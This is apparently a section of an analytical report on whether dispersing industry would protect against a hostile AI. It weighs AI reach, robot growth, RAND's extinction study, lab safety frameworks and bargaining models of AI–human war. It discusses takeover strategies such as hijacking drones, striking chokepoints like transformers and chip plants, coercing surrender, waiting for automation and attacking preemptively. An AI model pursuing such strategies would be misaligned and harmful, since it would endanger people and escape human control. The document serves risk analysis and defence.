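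An AI would need authority as much as skill. If a government gave an AI command of its drones and stopped requiring an officer to approve each strike, the AI could cross this threshold without hijacking anything. The drones would count as the AI's own if people could no longer recall them. *AI 2027* describes roughly this route, with governments handing over power because they trust their AIs and fear a rival.

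An AI that relies on people to supply its weapons can keep attacking only until its stock runs out once they stop. Suppose it commands 60,000 long-range drones and uses 10,000 a month. If workers stop delivering new drones on the day it turns on them, it can attack for six months. It could extend this by threatening the workers or concealing who the drones were for, but it would then also depend on being able to direct people. Scattered industry that could survive six months of attacks would outlast this AI, though it might not outlast one that could build replacement drones itself.

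### What forecasts of software progress leave out

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that an AI can complete (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It estimates how long each task takes skilled people, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, by the autumn of 2028 AI would handle tasks that take a skilled person a full working year.

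Planning an attack on a country's industry would take skilled people far longer than 27 hours, so longer horizons would help an attacker. But most of METR's tasks involve software, and models do worse where nobody can quickly check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An attack on industry would depend heavily on judgements that are hard to check quickly, such as which supplier a rival would turn to next.

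Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even for software the usual extrapolations are much too high. He compared them with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI on their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's rate. Naam also found that the gap between the extrapolations and real work was growing.

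The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They were influenced most by METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

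That estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the true figure were close to 1.3, there would be much less reason to change the forecasts.

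Even if the forecasts are right, an AI could do all white-collar work without being able to change a wheel bearing. A program can try a thousand solutions in an afternoon and keep the one that works, but a robot learns more slowly because physical trials take time and damage parts. If it strips a bolt's thread, it has to find another bolt, and a test of metal fatigue takes as long as the metal takes to fail. AI researchers could improve robots by designing better hands, simulations and control software, but somebody would still have to build the hands and try them. Forecasts of digital ability therefore apply most directly to network attacks and campaign planning. They are relevant to self-supporting production only insofar as they help predict how quickly such an AI could improve and build machines.

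### What it would take to do without people

Self-supporting production is much harder than automated production. A factory with no workers on its floor usually has technicians on call, and other companies make its spare parts. To run without any people, machines would have to find out why an unfamiliar pump has stopped, make or fetch a replacement part, and repair the robots that do the repairs.

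They would need raw materials too. S&P Global, a financial data company, found in 2023 that mines had taken almost 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Much of that time goes on exploration, finance and permits, which an AI that had seized a country could skip. It could also use existing mines or melt down cars. Scrap would provide steel and copper for a long time, but the rarer metals used in motors and electronics are much harder to separate.

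Advanced chips are probably the hardest product to make without people. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest patterns on chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Even with experienced engineers and all its usual suppliers, TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, took more than four years to go from announcing its first factory in Arizona, in May 2020, to starting production there in late 2024.

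An AI could put off making chips by using those that already exist. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% would have failed in a year, and half would still have been working after seven years. Many of the faults did not destroy a chip, so the chips might last longer. An AI that had taken over the world's data centres would therefore have years to learn to make chips, if it could keep the data centres powered and cooled.

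### How fast could robots multiply?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give the clearest estimate of robot growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to direct human workers at first, perhaps through headsets, and think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would later replace the workers. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that with current physical technology and full automation of mental work, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year, and faster as the technology improved. They suggest that much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as bacteria and some plants do.

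Doubling every year is fast, but it would still take years to produce a vast robot workforce. Growing from 100,000 robots to a billion takes about 13 doublings, which is about 13 years at that rate, or under seven years if each doubling takes six months. If people had already converted car factories and built ten million robots, reaching a billion would take fewer than seven doublings.

American aircraft production in the Second World War shows that output can grow at roughly this rate for a while. It rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, or four doublings in four years. But output tripled in the first year and grew by only about an eighth in the last. The country also drew on a huge economy that already made engines, aluminium and machine tools. A robot economy would have to expand all of those at once, and the slowest to grow would hold back the rest.

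People who expect fast growth reply that AI would find ways around the slowest steps. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. In this view, supply chains are slow largely because people have to negotiate, train and sleep. Millions of expert AIs could redesign a product around whatever parts were available, and direct people to build what robots could not.

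Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known sceptics, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because companies, regulators and workers change slowly and have to learn from real use. Much of this argument assumes that people remain in charge. An AI that had taken over would not wait for a safety regulator. But it would still have to find out how a new alloy behaves or why a furnace lining cracks, and it could not learn this from existing data if nobody had recorded it.

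A simple formula shows how much depends on the last few jobs that machines cannot do. If a share $h$ of the labour in each product still needs people, and the number of workers stays the same, output can grow by a factor of at most

$$1/h$$

If machines do 90% of the work, output can rise tenfold. If they do 99%, it can rise a hundredfold, which would look like an explosion. In both cases, production would still stop if the human workers stopped. This calculation assumes that nothing can replace the missing labour, so it exaggerates how suddenly production would stop. Stocks would last for a while, and robots might do some of the jobs badly.

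The two sides may therefore be talking about different kinds of robot economy. One that grows quickly with human help could plausibly follow within several years of AI that does all white-collar work, and it could give an AI an enormous strike force. An economy that needs no human help seems likely to take much longer, because the last 1% of the work includes the rarest repairs and the most specialised factories. No existing system is close to running without people. Today's robots do a few jobs that have been set up for them, and people build, supply and repair them.

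### RAND's four requirements for extinction

Vermeer also led a RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The researchers tried to disprove this by asking how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to cause extinction, without considering whether it would have that goal.

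They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead. Engineered pandemics were a plausible threat, but the AI would have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but large-scale production of much stronger greenhouse gases could. They found that every route would be extremely difficult and that the AI would need four things to succeed.

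| RAND's requirement | Nearest threshold | Would an AI need it to cripple industry? |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | None | No, a much narrower aim would do |
| Control of key physical systems | Stopping or damaging sites, a hijacked fleet, or a strike force | Yes, but perhaps only at a few chokepoints |
| People who help it and hide what it is doing | Directing enough people | Only at sites it cannot reach by other means |
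| Survival without people | Self-supporting production | No, unless it wants to keep operating afterwards |

Causing extinction is harder than destroying industry, mainly because an attack that kills almost everyone still fails. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Industry would fail long before that. An attack that cut off a country's power for a year could close most of its factories while most of its people survived.

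Killing everyone would also take longer than stopping industry. A society's collapse would leave survivors, whom the AI would have to keep pursuing after the power stations and repair crews had gone. That is why RAND requires it to be able to survive without people. An AI trying only to stop industry could finish before it ran out of spare parts, even if the attack eventually shut down the AI as well.

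RAND's reasoning about survivors is also an argument about dispersal. People are hard to wipe out because they can live in millions of places without sending one another parts every day, just as ten thousand independent workshops are harder to stop than one production line. Modern industry can't disperse as widely. Even a village that feeds itself can't make its own computer chips, so dispersal protects factories much less than it protects humanity from extinction.

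### What laboratories measure

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities that would require stronger precautions. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers cyber ability, which is the ability behind this report's first threshold, as well as biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself. Its highest cyber level, "Critical", is for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating in November 2026, and Constantin reports that AISI thought its own results supported the rating.

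The three companies' 2025 frameworks set no comparable threshold for physical reach. None of them required new precautions once an AI reached a given level of ability at commanding drones, keeping control of a fleet of robots or running a factory. Google DeepMind's September version covered cyber ability and added harmful manipulation, which is relevant to an AI's ability to direct people. Anthropic kept cyber ability under review without setting a formal threshold.

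This was understandable when the companies sold mainly text and code. Their existing thresholds do cover some of the danger, since an AI would probably have to get into a robot maker's network before it could hijack the robots. But a cyber test cannot show whether a model could use the robots after hijacking them. A company could measure that by giving a model a workshop of robots and recording how long it kept them working before a person had to step in. The result would depend on the robots as much as on the model, so robot makers would have to repeat the test as their machines improved.

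## Could something other than reach decide whether dispersal works?

Whether dispersal works may depend on something other than reach, such as how much warning people get, whether production can be split at all, whether the AI depends on human industry, or whether a threatened country would surrender before it lost its factories. An AI that could stop every factory in a country might leave them running because it needed what they made. An AI with very little reach might still cripple an industry that depended on a single plant.

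### Warning time, and who would pay

The main wave of the Soviet evacuation in 1941 took about six months and caused heavy losses of life and output. The attackers in Poland struck thirty energy sites in one day. If an AI attacked that suddenly, a concentrated industry would have no time to spread out, however much dispersal would have helped. A ten-year dispersal programme that started six months before the attack would be about 5% complete.

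Dispersal can still work in wartime if the attack is slow. Germany moved its aircraft plants to more than 300 sites in two months of 1944, while the Allies were bombing them. It could do this because it had idle capacity and the bombers needed months to work through their targets. An AI that had to build its own drones would also give defenders time, if people noticed the factories and realised they were for the AI. An AI that attacked through networks or took command of an army's existing drones might give no warning.

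Dispersing in advance avoids this problem, but the cost then comes every year and the benefit only if there is an attack. Suppose that dispersal costs a share $x$ of annual output, that the chance of an attack each year is $p$, and that dispersal would save $s$ years' worth of output if the attack came. Counting output alone, it is worthwhile only if

$$ps > x$$

If dispersal costs 2% of output a year and would save half a year's production in an attack, it is worth it only if the chance of an attack is above 4% a year. If it costs 10%, the chance has to be above 20%. Few governments would believe a figure that high until an attack was close. Counting lives as well as output would justify spending more, particularly on power, water and medicine.

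A company has even less reason to pay for dispersal than a government, because it bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to its customers and their customers. The chipmaker TSMC is building factories far from its base in Taiwan, but it is responding to American demand and political pressure, not fear of AI. *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company has raised its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, and that investors worry about its profits. TSMC might have built most of this capacity somewhere anyway, so the cost of dispersal is the extra expense of building and running the factories in Arizona instead of Taiwan.

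Electricity customers would probably pay for dispersal. In September 2026 the US Department of Energy committed $1.9 billion to getting more out of existing power lines, which is about 0.2% of the roughly $1 trillion that JPMorganChase estimates the grid needs by 2035 (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Yury Dvorkin, who led a Johns Hopkins University study of grid equipment, told Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, that Americans would "pay more and get less". A government would find it hard to ask the same customers to also pay for protection from an attack that might never come.

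### Products that are hard to split

TSMC's twelve new factories will not disperse advanced chipmaking, because all of them are planned for Arizona and would form a second cluster rather than twelve separate targets. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economy minister thinks the United States is unlikely to match the company's capacity in Taiwan. Even an attacker capable of only a few effective strikes could therefore do enormous damage to the supply of advanced chips.

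Both clusters also depend on ASML for their most advanced chip-printing machines. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML plans to raise output of its most important machines by about 30% in each of the next two years, or about 69% in total. Customers keep raising their forecasts of how many they will need, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) adds that demand should exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers already want to place orders for 2030. A chipmaker that lost its machines would therefore wait a very long time for replacements. If ASML lost its own plant, however, chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have for as long as they had spare parts.

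Large power transformers, which raise or lower the voltage of electricity, are a different kind of chokepoint because the grid already has them at thousands of scattered sites, but few factories can replace them. According to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026), they weigh up to 400 tons, makers design each one for its destination, and no warehouse holds replacements. Only one American mill makes the special steel in their cores. The United States imports about 80% of the large high-voltage units it buys, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*.

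In a survey from the second quarter of 2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid, Power Magazine reports. For the largest units, the wait can reach four years, according to analysts cited by pv magazine (2026). Tuddenham says the wait was about six months as recently as four years ago. The Johns Hopkins study forecasts that over the next four years the United States will have almost 15% fewer transformers than it needs if demand stays high, about 25% fewer if trade is also disrupted, and enough if demand grows modestly. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall in grid equipment, so the growth of AI is using up transformers that might otherwise have become spares.

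Transformers arguably aren't a separate factor from reach, because reach already includes repair time. The formula for repair time supports this. A substation that loses its only transformer every ten years and waits 128 weeks for another works about 80% of the time. With a suitable spare that took four weeks to install, it would work 99% of the time. With a second, independent substation instead, at least one of the two would work 96% of the time, so the spare is better and probably cheaper.

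The Johns Hopkins researchers suggest standardising transformers so that one can replace another. A common design is a shared weakness in factories full of software, but an attacker using only data can do little to exploit a transformer's design, because a transformer is mostly steel, copper and oil. Many damaged transformers do not need replacing. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 large transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The power company rerouted electricity, avoided a major blackout and had the substation working again in about four weeks.

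Advanced chips are a better example of a product for which something other than reach decides whether dispersal works. A factory that makes them takes more than four years to build, a stock of spares cannot replace it, and a country cannot split it among a hundred workshops. An attacker with only a handful of strikes could stop production, so dispersing the rest of industry would not protect the chip supply. Many factories could manage for some time with older chips, which companies make in many countries. AI developers would suffer much more, because the newest models run on the newest chips.

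### An attacker that needs the factories

An AI that wrecked the chip industry or the power grid might therefore destroy what it runs on. Some contributors to AI-safety forums argue that this gives an AI much more to lose from a takeover than people usually assume. Without workers, they say, the grid would fail within days and generators would break down within weeks or months. An AI would first have to get people to automate mines, factories and power stations. That would take time, during which they could catch it or switch it off.

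Others on the forums reply with a thought experiment in which everyone dies at once, leaving one AI as capable as a brilliant scientist, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and the AI could collect chips from houses and data centres, make more copies of itself and use each robot to repair the other. It might eventually make its own chips with electron beams, which draw patterns far more slowly than ASML's machines but need much simpler equipment. An AI in no hurry could make up for this by building millions of electron-beam machines.

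The main sceptic in the discussion had assumed that the AI depended on the grid. He conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though slowly and painfully, but he still thought it mattered whether people had weeks or years to respond. He seems right about that. The thought experiment also assumes robots that can repair each other without help, which no existing robots can do, so it describes a later and more capable AI than the one he was arguing about.

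But an AI has options besides wrecking industry or leaving it alone. It could wait until companies had automated their factories for their own profit. It could take over the factories intact by promising wealth and new medicines to people who gave it control. Or it could spare whatever it needed and attack the rest. A car factory makes nothing that a data centre needs to keep running, so the AI would lose little by stopping it over a network.

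An AI would have most reason to spare power stations, transformers and chip plants, which include some of the hardest sites to disperse. Factories that draw electricity from the same grid as the AI's data centres would share some of this protection, because the AI could not black out the whole grid without cutting off its own supply. The protection weakens as data centres get their own power. Some developers already build gas-fired power stations beside data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

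An AI's own needs can matter more than its reach. If it could shut down every power station in a country, but its own computers ran on the same grid and had only a few days' fuel for backup generators, it would have a strong reason to leave the power on, however widely the country's factories were dispersed. But this restraint depends on the AI wanting to keep operating and judging its needs correctly. It would not apply to an AI that attacked one country from data centres in another, as an AI working for a hostile government probably would.

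### Giving in before the factories are gone

An AI that wanted to keep the factories might try threats instead. One forum reply to RAND's study of extinction argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone, because people surrender once resistance looks hopeless. Its example is the Netherlands, whose army surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nearly nine million inhabitants.

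If an AI could force a country to surrender, as Germany forced the Netherlands to in 1940, dispersal might only preserve factories for the AI to use. The number of Dutch factories and the distance between them did not affect the result. After the surrender, the electronics company Philips continued production at Eindhoven under German control, and British aircraft bombed its works there in December 1942.

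But bombing was only one reason the Dutch surrendered. German troops had already overrun much of the country in five days of fighting, and the German command was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch government escaped to London and stayed in the war. An AI that could send only data could cause great hardship, but it would have no army to show that resistance was useless.

Other countries endured much more and fought on. Britain did so after German raids killed about 43,000 civilians between September 1940 and May 1941, roughly 0.09% of its population and seven times the Dutch share. When bombers wrecked the main Spitfire works at Southampton, its managers spread production among garages and workshops across southern England. Germany resisted far heavier bombing until Allied armies overran it, and Ukraine has kept fighting through repeated winter attacks on its power stations. Japan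 is a harder case because it surrendered before anyone had invaded its main islands. It did so after two atomic bombs, a naval blockade and a Soviet declaration of war, and historians still disagree about which mattered most.

The political scientist Robert Pape studied air campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996) and concluded that hurting civilians rarely makes a government give in. He found that governments are more likely to give in when they no longer see how their forces could succeed. If Pape is right, surviving factories matter even when an attacker relies on threats, because a country that can still make weapons has more reason to hold out. Dispersal could therefore help prevent a surrender, unless the attacker was so strong that weapons made no difference.

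### Why a bargain might fail

A threatened country also has to believe that the attacker will stop if it gives in. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines this using a standard model of war as a failure to bargain. Imagine that an AI and humanity are fighting over a fixed stock of resources. The AI wins everything with probability $p$, but the war destroys a share $d$. The AI can then expect $p(1-d)$ from fighting, and humanity can expect

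$$(1-p)(1-d)$$

The amounts the two sides expect from war add up to only $1-d$, where $d$ is the fraction of resources destroyed, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each expects 40% from fighting, and both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

Disagreement about the odds can make such a deal impossible. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56%, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks disagreement is especially likely here because test scores do not translate into chances of victory, there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. An AI might also decide so fast that people would have to rush their responses, which makes mistakes more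 likely.

Dispersal could add to this problem. In 1944, Allied intelligence greatly underestimated how many aircraft Germany was building, partly because the plants were scattered and hidden. An AI that similarly underestimated its opponents might attack when it would otherwise have accepted a deal. Defenders might therefore do better to publicise how much of their industry could survive while hiding its location.

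Even if both sides agree about the odds, a bargain may not last when one side is growing stronger. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war now and will have an 80% chance in three years, with 20% of the resources still lost in any war. If people fight now, they can expect 56% of the resources. If they wait, the AI will be able to expect 64% from fighting and will accept nothing less, leaving people with at most 36%. The AI could promise not to use its future strength, but nobody could enforce the promise. People would therefore do better to attack at once, and an AI that foresaw this might attack before they did.

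Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could agree to limit a war once it began. Human enemies have often stopped at rivers or borders, or spared each other's cities, because both sides had something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, and its data centres may be in human cities. A human army usually weakens with distance from home, which helps keep distant countries at peace. Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

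Goldstein is largely right about an AI that acts only through networks, but less so about one with its own machines. Drones need launch sites, fuel and repair shops, and their range is limited, so such an AI would have something like a territory to defend and would find distant targets harder to hit. Data centres also have fixed locations. He suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any conflict could centre on its borders.

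His argument covers only AI whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's, because a much stronger AI would have little reason to bargain and a much weaker one would pose little threat. Within that range, surviving factories matter more if he is right, since people who could not trust a settlement would have more reason to keep fighting.

### When reach still decides

These considerations would matter at different stages of an AI's growth. While it depended on people for power and chips, that dependence would do more than any lack of reach to keep it from destroying the grid. If it became so strong that people saw no hope of resisting, they might surrender with most of their factories intact. Reach would matter most between those stages, when the AI could have its own power supply and weapons but be unable to win quickly. As in 1944, much would then depend on which factories kept working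 during a long war.

Even then, reach would decide whether dispersal works only for products that many sites can make and whose production people had already spread among them. Small drones assembled in workshops fit that description. Advanced chips do not, and for large transformers the number of spares would matter more than the number of sites. The main exception to this order of events is a hostile government's AI. Its computers and power supply would be safe abroad, so it would not need to spare the target country's industry, and its reach could be decisive from the first day.
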